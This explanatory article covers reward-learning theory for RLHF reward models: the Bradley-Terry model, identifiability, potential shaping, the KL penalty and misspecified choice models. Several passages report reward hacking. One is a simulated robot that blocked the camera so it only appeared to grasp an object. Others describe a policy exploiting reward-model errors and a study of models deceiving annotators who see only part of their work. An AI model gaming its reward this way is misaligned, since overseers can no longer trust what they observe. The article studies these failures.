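# Reward-Learning Theory Applied to RLHF Reward Models

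## What is an RLHF reward model, and which questions did reward-learning researchers bring to it?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from what they do or judge to be good. It produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each action or outcome, so that a machine built to seek high numbers does what people want. For about two decades, most of the work concerned robots, video games and small simulated worlds. Then AI companies adopted one of its methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots, and several reward-learning theorists began asking the same questions about RLHF that they had been asking about robots.

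In RLHF, human annotators choose the better of two answers from a language model. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. Engineers then train the language model to write answers that score well. This training uses the scores in place of the annotators' judgments, so the reward model's errors in predicting those judgments can carry over into the language model's behavior.

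### From comparisons to a chatbot

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI used this procedure to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers started from GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model could follow instructions to some extent, and the later stages of training built on it.

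The annotators then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so a modest amount of reading produces a lot of data. Comparing answers is also easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey of the statistics of the method. In an example they give from a public dataset, someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. A reward model would learn from the prompt, the two answers and the choice, with no record of whether the person cared about the correct name, the caution or the length.

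The reward model in InstructGPT was a copy of the language model with its last layer, the one that produces words, replaced by a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the number it gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$. To connect these numbers with choices, the designer needs an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

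$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

The probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. With a gap of 0, the annotator picks each response half the time. With a gap of 1, they pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference in points to predict how often one player beats another. Papers on reward learning often call a person who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they usually pick the better option but err more often when the two are close.

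Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that people actually made become as probable as possible. For a pair in which the annotator preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}.$$

If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 higher than the other, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the preferred response scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31, so training adjusts the scores most strongly on pairs the model ranks the wrong way round. If 100 annotators see the same pair and 73 choose the first answer, the loss over all their choices is lowest when the first answer scores about 1 higher. One annotator who saw the pair 100 times and chose the first answer 73 times would produce the same gap. Disagreement among people and one person's uncertainty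 therefore have the same effect on the scores, and some of the later theory depends on this.

Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues fixed the constant by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. Their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the annotators who supplied the training data and 69.6% of choices by other annotators. Two annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, so by this measure the models did nearly as well as another annotator would have. The Bradley–Terry model treats all the choices they failed to predict, more than a quarter of the total, as noise.

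In the last stage the language model becomes the policy, reinforcement learning's word for a rule that gives probabilities to possible actions, which here are responses. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation nudges the policy towards answers with higher scores, in steps of limited size. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this and needed no human labels on them. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and over the policy's own responses, was in essence

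$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the model that had only imitated the contractors, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term. (The InstructGPT team also experimented with mixing in some ordinary text prediction, to keep the model from losing older skills.) That second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the policy has come to give a response ten times the probability that the starting model gave it, that response costs $2.3\beta$. The response is worth the move only if its reward rises by more than that.

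The penalty guards against errors in the reward model. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the scores without giving better answers. The designers of RLHF added this safeguard before theorists had described the errors.

The method worked well by its designers' standard. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and did not claim to have aligned it with human values in general. Later methods such as direct preference optimisation train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

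### Reward learning before language models

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward a person is pursuing from their behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that achieves it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the inverse problem in 2000, and researchers have since applied the method to animals as well as people. The inference requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how actions follow from rewards. For example, the algorithm might assume that the person always acts optimally, or does so with occasional slips.

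*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025), a doctoral thesis, describes two difficulties in inferring rewards from behaviour. First, different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A driver who takes the long way home may enjoy the view or may be avoiding a toll, and watching the same journey a thousand times will not settle which. A reward is only partially identifiable if even unlimited data would leave it undetermined in this way. Second, the behavioural model will be wrong, because human action depends on desire in ways that cognitive science has not fully described, while the usual models assume some form of noisy optimality. Here, a misspecified choice model means a wrong assumption of this kind, about either actions or comparisons.

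Demonstrations have practical limits too. Someone must be able to give a good one, which is hard when the machine is a robot with many joints and a body unlike any animal's. An algorithm that learns from demonstrations also struggles to surpass the demonstrator. In 2011, two groups independently proposed learning from qualitative feedback, such as comparisons between behaviours, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023).

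Six years later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the idea work with large neural networks. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. Each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With about an hour of feedback, the team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. They fitted the reward with the Bradley–Terry loss given above, scoring each clip by its return, the sum of the rewards of its steps. They also modified the Bradley–Terry model to include a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

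By 2020 Hong Jun Jeon and colleagues had drawn these strands together under the name reward-rational choice. They treated all feedback as a choice from a set of options, each standing for some behaviour, and assumed that the probability of a person picking an option grows exponentially with the reward of that behaviour. In a comparison the options are two clips or two answers, and in a demonstration they are everything the demonstrator could have done. Most of the theorists later applied this view of RLHF to language models. On this account, a comparison is evidence about a reward only given an assumption about how the annotator chose, so an error in that assumption leads to an error in the learned reward.

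### Four old questions, put to RLHF

Researchers made progress on identifiability first. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, Stuart Russell, Alessandro Abate and Adam Gleave set out to describe exactly which rewards fit unlimited data equally well, for both demonstrations and comparisons, and whether the remaining ambiguity matters for the intended use. The paper was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023 but first appeared in March 2022, the same month as the InstructGPT paper and eight months before ChatGPT. Its setting is the abstract decision problem of reinforcement learning, and it does not focus on language models.

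Three months after that preprint, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) examined the choice model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Using a small grid world, they asked whether people compare clips by the sum of rewards inside each clip, as Christiano and colleagues had assumed, or by regret, meaning how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible. In October 2023, W. Bradley Knox, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Serena Booth, Scott Niekum and Peter Stone, now joined by Sigurdur Orn Adalgeirsson and Anca Dragan, extended the question to chatbots. Their paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), reinterpreted the training of InstructGPT, ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. A later paper in the same line, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), addresses the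 mismatch between people and preference models by trying to change how people respond, as its title indicates.

Earlier research on annotator disagreement was less unified. Some researchers had modelled it directly, others had studied human irrationality, and others had studied systems that pursue several objectives at once. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treated all of these as one problem, which they named hidden context. They defined it as anything that affects an annotator's judgment but does not reach the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They studied how a single score averages over people the model cannot distinguish, drawing more on voting theory than on robotics.

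Human evaluators can also lack information. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture as a visual cue. That fix doesn't work for a chatbot that reads web pages its user never opens. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang, Davis Foote, Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan, Erik Jenner and Scott Emmons therefore asked what RLHF rewards under partial observability, when annotators see only part of what the model did.

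| Question | Older form | Who put it to RLHF | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do comparisons determine the reward? | Demonstrations that several rewards explain equally well, a problem known since Ng and Russell | Skalse and colleagues | March 2022, published 2023 |
| What if people do not choose as the reward model assumes? | Summed reward or regret, in a grid world, in the 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues | Knox and colleagues | October 2023 |
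| What does a single score make of annotators who differ? | Separate studies of disagreement, irrationality and multiple objectives | Siththaranjan and colleagues | December 2023 |
| What if annotators see only part of the work? | The robot hand that seemed to grasp, described by OpenAI | Lang and colleagues | February 2024 |

### Skalse's research programme

Skalse also lists seven questions he thinks a theory of reward learning should answer in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay he wrote as he was finishing his doctorate. The first four are mainly there to make the fifth answerable. They ask how to express a goal, how similar two goals must be before it is safe to pursue one in place of the other, how to measure that similarity, and what goes wrong when the goals are not similar enough. Similarity is hard to measure because the size of a change in the rewards doesn't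 show how much the best behaviour changes. Multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the numbers a lot but leaves the best behaviour the same, whereas flipping the sign of a very small reward barely changes the numbers but makes the best behaviour the worst.

The fifth question is which learning methods are guaranteed to converge to a good reward. Skalse asks whether the reward model would end up good enough if RLHF ran forever on fresh comparisons, and if not, which errors would persist. The sixth is how sensitive a method is to wrong assumptions. His example is an algorithm that assumes people discount the future at a constant rate when they actually discount hyperbolically, steeply at first and more gradually later. The inferred reward might be slightly off, or it might be useless. He regards the difference as crucial because every method relies on some assumption about human psychology,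 and no such assumption will be exactly right. He would trust only a method that is reasonably robust to these errors. The last question is how best to optimise a reward known to be within some distance of the right one.

He ultimately wants a quantitative guarantee based on assumptions that an outsider can check, because he doubts that experiments alone can provide enough assurance about very powerful systems. Much of his own work has been on inverse reinforcement learning rather than RLHF, partly because data on people's ordinary behaviour is far more plentiful than labelled comparisons, though it is useful only if the inference from it can be trusted. He thought the central theory might take one to three years if others gave it somewhat more attention. He concedes that the theory would leave a large gap because it addresses whether the reward is right, not whether a trained system pursues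 the reward it was given, and he allows that the second problem may be bigger.

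## Can pairwise comparisons determine the reward?

Suppose a user asks a factual question and annotators compare three replies: the correct answer (A), an admission that the model does not know (B), and a confident wrong answer (C). Over many comparisons, they prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two replies is the natural logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer the first to the second, so these gaps are about 1 and 2. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C fit these choices, as do 13, 12 and 10 or any other numbers with the same gaps.

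The model also predicts the result for a pair nobody has compared. A and C are 3 apart, so annotators should prefer A to C 95% of the time. If they did so only 80% of the time, no rewards would fit all the comparisons, and the assumption about how people choose, which the next section covers, would be wrong. If people do choose as assumed, and data are unlimited, the comparisons determine the three rewards except for a constant added to all of them. Skalse and colleagues asked how far this holds for behaviour that runs over many steps, and whether the remaining ambiguity does any harm.

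### When two rewards amount to the same thing

They treat a source of data as a function $f$ that takes a reward and returns the data it would produce in unlimited quantity. For comparisons, $f(R)$ is the full list of preference probabilities, one for every pair. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of data will separate the two rewards, and a learning algorithm could settle on either. The intended use of the reward is a function too. For an engineer who wants the best policy, $g(R)$ is the set of policies that are optimal under $R$. The ambiguity is harmless when, for every pair of rewards,

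$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

The condition is that any two rewards the data cannot distinguish must lead to the same policies. The example with three replies meets it because A ranks highest whatever the constant is. Earlier researchers usually responded to ambiguity by adding assumptions until only one reward remained. With this condition, an engineer can instead leave the ambiguity in place and check whether it matters for the task.

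The approach also lets us compare data sources by how much ambiguity they leave about the reward. If one source can be computed from another, it has all of the other's ambiguity and perhaps more, since a calculation cannot restore lost information. When each of two sources resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves, using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone.

The theorems concern the standard decision problem of reinforcement learning. An agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, moves to state $s'$ with some probability, and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. A trajectory is an infinite sequence of such steps, and a fragment is a finite piece of one. The return $G$ is the sum of the rewards after discounting, which multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

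### Potential shaping

With many steps, the reward is ambiguous in another way besides the constant, because the same return can come from rewards given early or late. For example, a delivery robot travels from a depot to a halfway point and then to a customer's door, where the task ends. It receives 0 for the first step and 10 for the second, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so its return from the depot is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

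Now attach a number, called a potential, to each place: 5 to the halfway point and 0 to the depot and the door. Change the reward of every step by the rule

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the potential. Reaching the halfway point now earns $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, and the last step earns $10 - 5 = 5$. The return is $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$, as before. A robot that goes halfway and turns back gets 4.5 and then loses 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so it gains nothing from the trip. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this change, potential shaping, leaves the optimal policies the same in every environment.

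This is because the added terms cancel over a whole trajectory from $s_0$, except for the first potential, so the return changes by exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent cannot choose where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

### What each kind of comparison leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out the remaining ambiguity for several kinds of feedback, and the table gives their results. An "unreachable" step is one the agent cannot get to from any starting state, and an "impossible" step is one the environment rules out.

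| What people judge | How they choose | What unlimited data leave open | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories, each with its exact return | No choice, they report the number | Shaping with $\Phi = 0$ at every start; rewards of unreachable steps | 3.7 |
| Any two fragments | Bradley–Terry | Rewards of impossible steps only | 3.8 |
| Any two whole trajectories | Bradley–Terry | Shaping with $\Phi$ equal to one constant $k$ at every start; rewards of unreachable steps | 3.9 |
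| Any two fragments | Without error | Rewards of impossible steps; the scale; in some environments any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zeros at zero | 3.10 |
| Any two whole trajectories | Without error | At least the ambiguity in Theorem 3.9 and the scale, and in some environments more | 3.11 |
| Any two gambles over whole trajectories | Without error | Exactly the ambiguity in Theorem 3.9 and the scale | 3.12 |

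The proof for fragments takes one line. Compare a single step with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens and the return is 0. The log-odds of that comparison are the reward of the step:

$$R(s,a,s') = \log \frac{P(\text{step} \succ \text{nothing})}{1 - P(\text{step} \succ \text{nothing})}.$$

Theorem 3.8 describes the most that comparisons could reveal, and it assumes richer data than Christiano and colleagues collected. Their annotators always compared two clips, never a clip against nothing.

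Comparisons of whole trajectories determine all returns up to a constant $k$, because the log-odds of each trajectory against a fixed reference trajectory give its return relative to the reference. If two step-by-step rewards have returns that differ by a constant, the rewards differ by shaping. To see why, suppose a fixed path leads to an intermediate state $s$. The path contributes the same amount to the difference in returns whatever happens afterwards, so the rest of the difference must be the same for every continuation from $s$. The rest is therefore a single number for each $s$, which is the potential $\Phi(s)$.

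In a fixed environment, Bradley–Terry comparisons are enough to compute an optimal policy, even though infinitely many rewards fit them, because shaping never changes the best policy and unreachable steps never occur. Demonstrations are also enough under the usual models of how a demonstrator acts, but error-free comparisons are not.

### Why annotators' errors carry information

Suppose the annotators made no mistakes and always preferred A to B, B to C and A to C. Their comparisons would determine only the order of the rewards, so rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C would fit them as well as 3, 1 and 0.

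The difference between the two sets of rewards matters only when the chatbot is unsure of its answer. If it is only 50% sure, it must choose between admitting ignorance (B) and guessing, which has an even chance of giving a right answer (A) or a wrong one (C). If the rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, admitting ignorance is worth 2 and guessing is worth 1.5 on average, so it should admit ignorance. If they are 3, 1 and 0, it should guess, because admitting ignorance is worth only 1. More generally, the chatbot should guess when its confidence exceeds two thirds under the first set of rewards, and one third under the second. Even perfect judges can't determine which set is right if they compare only single replies and never gambles.

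Pairwise comparisons can determine the reward because annotators make errors, and they make more of them when the options are close. An annotator who picks A over B 73% of the time shows how much better A is, whereas one who always picks A shows only that A is better. Surprisingly, then, noisy comparisons are less ambiguous than noiseless ones.

Behaviour with many steps can be an exception, because its rewards add up. Skalse and colleagues give an environment in which one action earns 1 and another earns $1+\gamma$. Doing the second once ties with doing the first twice, and any reward that respects the tie must keep the same ratio, so the order alone determines the reward except for its scale. A chatbot's replies are each judged whole and only once, so there are no such sums to compare.

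However, this information depends on the exact form of the annotators' errors. If annotators chose the better reply 90% of the time regardless of the gap, the percentages would again reveal only the order. Smaller departures from the assumed form change the estimated gaps. If annotators also answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the same 73% and 88% imply gaps of 1.13 and 2.47 instead of 1 and 2, and the chatbot should guess when its confidence exceeds 69% instead of 67%. This shift is small, but it grows as preferences approach certainty, because under the 10% assumption no gap can produce a preference stronger than 95%.

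Even the scale of the rewards comes from an assumption, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes how consistent annotators are. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension in which the probability of a choice depends on $b\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $b$ is larger for annotators whose choices track the reward more closely. A single annotator's choices then reveal only the product of $b$ and the reward, so doubling $b$ and halving the reward would leave the choice probabilities unchanged.

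*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar point for a model in which each response has an average reward and its own Gaussian spread. Comparisons can't determine the additive constant or the joint scale of the averages and spreads. In Bradley–Terry, only the constant is undetermined, because the noise is fixed in advance. The paper proposes adding two labels that apply to single responses instead of pairs. If the Gaussian model is right, the probabilities of the two labels determine each response's average and spread.

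### One constant for every prompt

A prompt can play the part of the starting state, and a whole response the part of a single action. Many RLHF methods make this simplification, as Liu and colleagues note. One thing changes. Theorem 3.9 allows comparisons between trajectories with different starts, which is why only one constant $k$ remains. RLHF annotators compare answers to the same prompt, and nobody asks them whether a good recipe beats a good proof. If $r(x,y)$ fits their choices, so does

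$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

for any function $c$ of the prompt. A reward model could score every answer about cooking 50 points above every answer about law and still fit perfectly. The shift that Ouyang and colleagues applied to InstructGPT's scores fixed one overall constant, and every other feature of $c(x)$ stayed free.

For training it makes no difference, as a short derivation shows. Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. KL-penalised training seeks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

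$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

with $\pi_0$ and $\beta$ as in the previous section. Define a candidate

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

in which $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Put this into the quantity to maximise, and it becomes

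$$\beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The last sum is the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two agree, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward for this prompt multiplies both $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and $Z$ by $e^{c/\beta}$, and the two factors cancel. Direct preference optimisation relies on this cancellation. Its loss contains only reward differences between two responses to one prompt, so $Z$ drops out. Computing $Z$ would be infeasible because it sums over all possible responses.

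The constant does matter to anyone who uses the scores directly. An engineer who looks for the prompts on which a chatbot does worst, or discards every answer below a fixed score, is comparing scores across prompts, and the annotators' choices don't justify that comparison.

### The scale trades off against the penalty

Multiplying every reward by $a$ changes the exponent from $r(y)/\beta$ to $a\,r(y)/\beta$, which has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by $a$. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability and $\beta = 1$. With rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the trained policy gives them about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. Adding 10 to each reward leaves the policy unchanged. Doubling the rewards to 6, 4 and 0 gives 88%, 12% and 0.2%, the same as keeping the original rewards and setting $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the original rewards make A about 22,000 times as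 likely as B, although annotators chose B over A more than a quarter of the time.

A single unknown scale is therefore a minor problem, because the engineer can offset it with $\beta$. Liu and colleagues note that tuning the penalty can materially affect how the final model behaves, so $\beta$ still needs to be chosen carefully. A scale that varies from prompt to prompt is harder to deal with, since no single $\beta$ can offset it. If annotators are consistent about arithmetic and erratic about poetry, the fitted reward gaps will be wide for arithmetic and narrow for poetry, and training will push the policy further on arithmetic even where people care equally about both.

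*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attempts to learn a separate scale for each prompt, which acts much like a temperature. Preference datasets often contain only one pair of responses per prompt, and a strong preference in that pair could come from either a wide gap between the responses or a large scale. Because one comparison cannot separate the two, the method has to use information from other prompts. It first fits the scale using frozen auxiliary policies that never trained on the prompt in question, then trains the final policy.

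Sparse data cause a more basic problem. The derivation of 3, 2 and 0 needed a chain of comparisons from A through B to C. If annotators compare A with B, and C with D, but never compare across the pairs, each pair has its own free constant. This time the constants do not cancel, because the policy must still divide its probability between A and C. With one pair per prompt and practically unlimited possible responses, almost every response lacks a chain of comparisons to the others, and its score depends on how the network generalises from other prompts.

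Liu and colleagues show the scope and limits of such generalisation when the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. The fit then depends only on how the features differ within each compared pair. If no pair differs in whether the response cites an invented source, the data provide no information about the weight of that feature. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using the theory of consumer choice, where economists have used the same logit formula since Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s. It accepts that RLHF can produce useful policies, but warns against treating the learned reward as a measure of people's welfare, because the comparisons determine the reward only partly, and only for the cases they cover.

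Liu and colleagues recommend that users of a reward model either impose a normalisation or interpret the scores only through the comparisons and rankings they imply. Rankings are enough for a system that generates several answers and returns the highest-scoring one, but not for KL-penalised training, in which the probabilities depend on the size of every gap between scores.

### What fails to carry over to a new setting

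So far the environment has stayed the same. Skalse and colleagues also prove a theorem (4.2) about learning a reward in one environment and using it in another, and for some kinds of data the result is strongly negative.

A robot can take a shortcut that gets it through half the time and leaves it stuck half the time. Demonstrations can reveal at most the shortcut's average reward. If that average is 5, the rewards for getting through and getting stuck could be 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or even $-126.25$ and $136.25$. In a new environment where the shortcut works 90% of the time, these pairs give average rewards of 9, 1 and $-100$ respectively. The theorem states that, for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed, the new average could be any number. The proof uses two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. They always have a common solution because two different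 probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

This result applies to every data source that reveals no more than a Q-function, which gives the expected return from taking each action in each state. Such sources include demonstrations by optimal and Boltzmann-rational experts. The result also assumes that people care which outcome occurs. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is no reward to redistribute between outcomes, so the problem disappears. But a designer who writes the reward that way is assuming that people don't mind whether the robot gets stuck.

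The theorem does not apply to comparisons between trajectories. An annotator who watches one robot get through and another get stuck is judging the outcomes themselves, so the choices reveal a reward for each outcome. (A later section covers annotators who see only part of what happened.) Shaping remains harmless in the new environment as long as the discount is unchanged. However, the comparisons do not determine the reward of steps that could not occur in the old environment, which becomes a problem if those steps are possible in the new one.

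For language models, new prompts and new tools do this. Comparisons of chat replies contain no evidence about whether deleting a file is good or bad. Once a chatbot can delete files, the reward model will score deletions, but any score would fit the comparison data. The actual score depends on how the network extrapolates. It may well be sensible, but the theorems don't guarantee that.

The new setting can also arise during training, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, training moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in the preference data. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows how strongly the KL penalty limits this shift. A response that starts a million times less likely than another becomes equally likely once its reward is $13.8\beta$ higher. At $\beta = 1$ that takes a very large error in the reward model, but at $\beta = 0.1$ an error of 1.4 points is enough, which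 is little more than the gap between A and B. A later section explains how such errors, including those caused by finite data, lead to bad policies.

### Bounding the worst case

Skalse and colleagues propose a test that treats data as too ambiguous for a given purpose unless every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this test treats a slight discrepancy the same as a catastrophic one, and they propose measuring the loss instead.

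Lazzati and Metelli start from the set of all rewards that fit the feedback. Most existing algorithms pick one member of this set arbitrarily and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the action or estimate with the smallest worst-case loss over the set, and they call that loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. The engineer can go ahead if this loss is small, but otherwise needs more feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee.

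Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, does this for one task, estimating how much better one policy is than another under a person's unknown reward. Among the rewards that fit the feedback, it searches for the one that favours the first policy most and the one that favours it least. The best estimate is the midpoint of the two resulting gaps, and the worst-case error is half the difference between them. They prove that the number of samples and computing steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided at least one reward satisfies all the feedback with some margin.

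In one example, the Rob-ReL algorithm is applied to a simulated road with three lanes and three kinds of object. A person called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, and the algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. The true difference in value is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and error-free comparisons, were consistent with differences from $-0.62$ to $1.02$. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary reward that fit the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

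Because the range runs from $-0.62$ to $1.02$, the feedback does not determine which policy Alice prefers. Rob-ReL does not remove that ambiguity, but its range makes the ambiguity visible, which an ordinary reward model's single score does not. Halving the error is the largest possible gain, not a typical one, because an arbitrary reward might land closer to the truth than the midpoint. The range is finite only because every reward is assumed to lie between 0 and 1. Error-free comparisons do not fix the scale, so without that assumption the gap could be any size. The road has 12 states, and the experimenters gave the algorithm the exact policies and dynamics for simplicity. Rob-ReL also searches over a table with a reward for each state, action and time step, and no one could write down such a table for a language model's responses.

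## What happens when people do not choose as the reward model assumes?

The rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for the correct answer (A), the admission of ignorance (B) and the confident wrong answer (C) came partly from the annotators' choices. They also depended on the assumption that people tend to pick the reply they value more, with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry curve. Annotators who usually pick the reply they value *less* would make the same choices if their rewards were −3, −2 and 0. So would annotators who value all three replies equally but choose out of a habit that happens to favour A over B 73% of the time. More comparisons won't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same result for every pair.

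The problem extends beyond comparisons, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward and a planner, which is the function that turns a reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. We cannot rule out any reward, even if we know all of a person's behaviour, because for each reward some planner produces that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. If an assistant acts on a guess about the reward, then whatever policy it follows, some reward compatible with the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half of the worst possible regret.

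Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit the data, is not enough to identify what a person values. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Several absurd explanations are only a few lines longer than that program. In one, the person values nothing and acts by fixed habit. In another, the person values doing exactly what they do at every moment. The true explanation is longer because it must also specify details such as how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes hardly any extra code, so simplicity can't even separate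 a person's values from their exact opposite.

The argument about reversal is a proof, provided the programming language can express such simple operations briefly. The claim that the true explanation is longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples from psychology. They concluded that inference needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about reasonable behaviour that observation alone can't supply. People evidently share some of these, because they often agree about each other's mistakes. In RLHF, the Bradley–Terry model supplies these assumptions. Few people would give up its central claim, that annotators favour the better reply more often than the worse one. Its finer details are easier to doubt, and the practical question is how much damage an error in them does.

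### Errors about demonstrators

Much of the theory of misspecified choice models concerns demonstrations, not comparisons. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed that some wrong assumptions still lead to a reward with the right best policy. If the algorithm assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the details of the person's errors hardly matter, provided that the best action in each state is also the one they take most often. The algorithm assigns higher value to more frequent actions, and some reward fits any mixture of actions in which none has probability zero, so the most frequent action is the best one under the inferred reward.

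Wrong assumptions about how the person weighs the future do more harm. Suppose a courier takes the delivery robot's place, earns 10 for the last step to the door, and multiplies rewards by 0.8 for each step of delay. Delivering is worth 8 to her and staying at the depot is worth 0, so she delivers. A second courier gets 80 for reaching the halfway point and −90 for the last step, which is the first courier's reward after potential shaping with a discount of 0.8. Delivering is worth $80 - 0.8 \times 90 = 8$ to him, so he delivers too. An engineer who assumes a discount of 0.9 would calculate that delivering is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ to the first courier but $80 - 0.9 \times 90 = -1$ to the second, who should therefore stay at the depot. Because the two couriers behave identically, whatever reward the engineer infers is wrong for one of them. In a sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of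 Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

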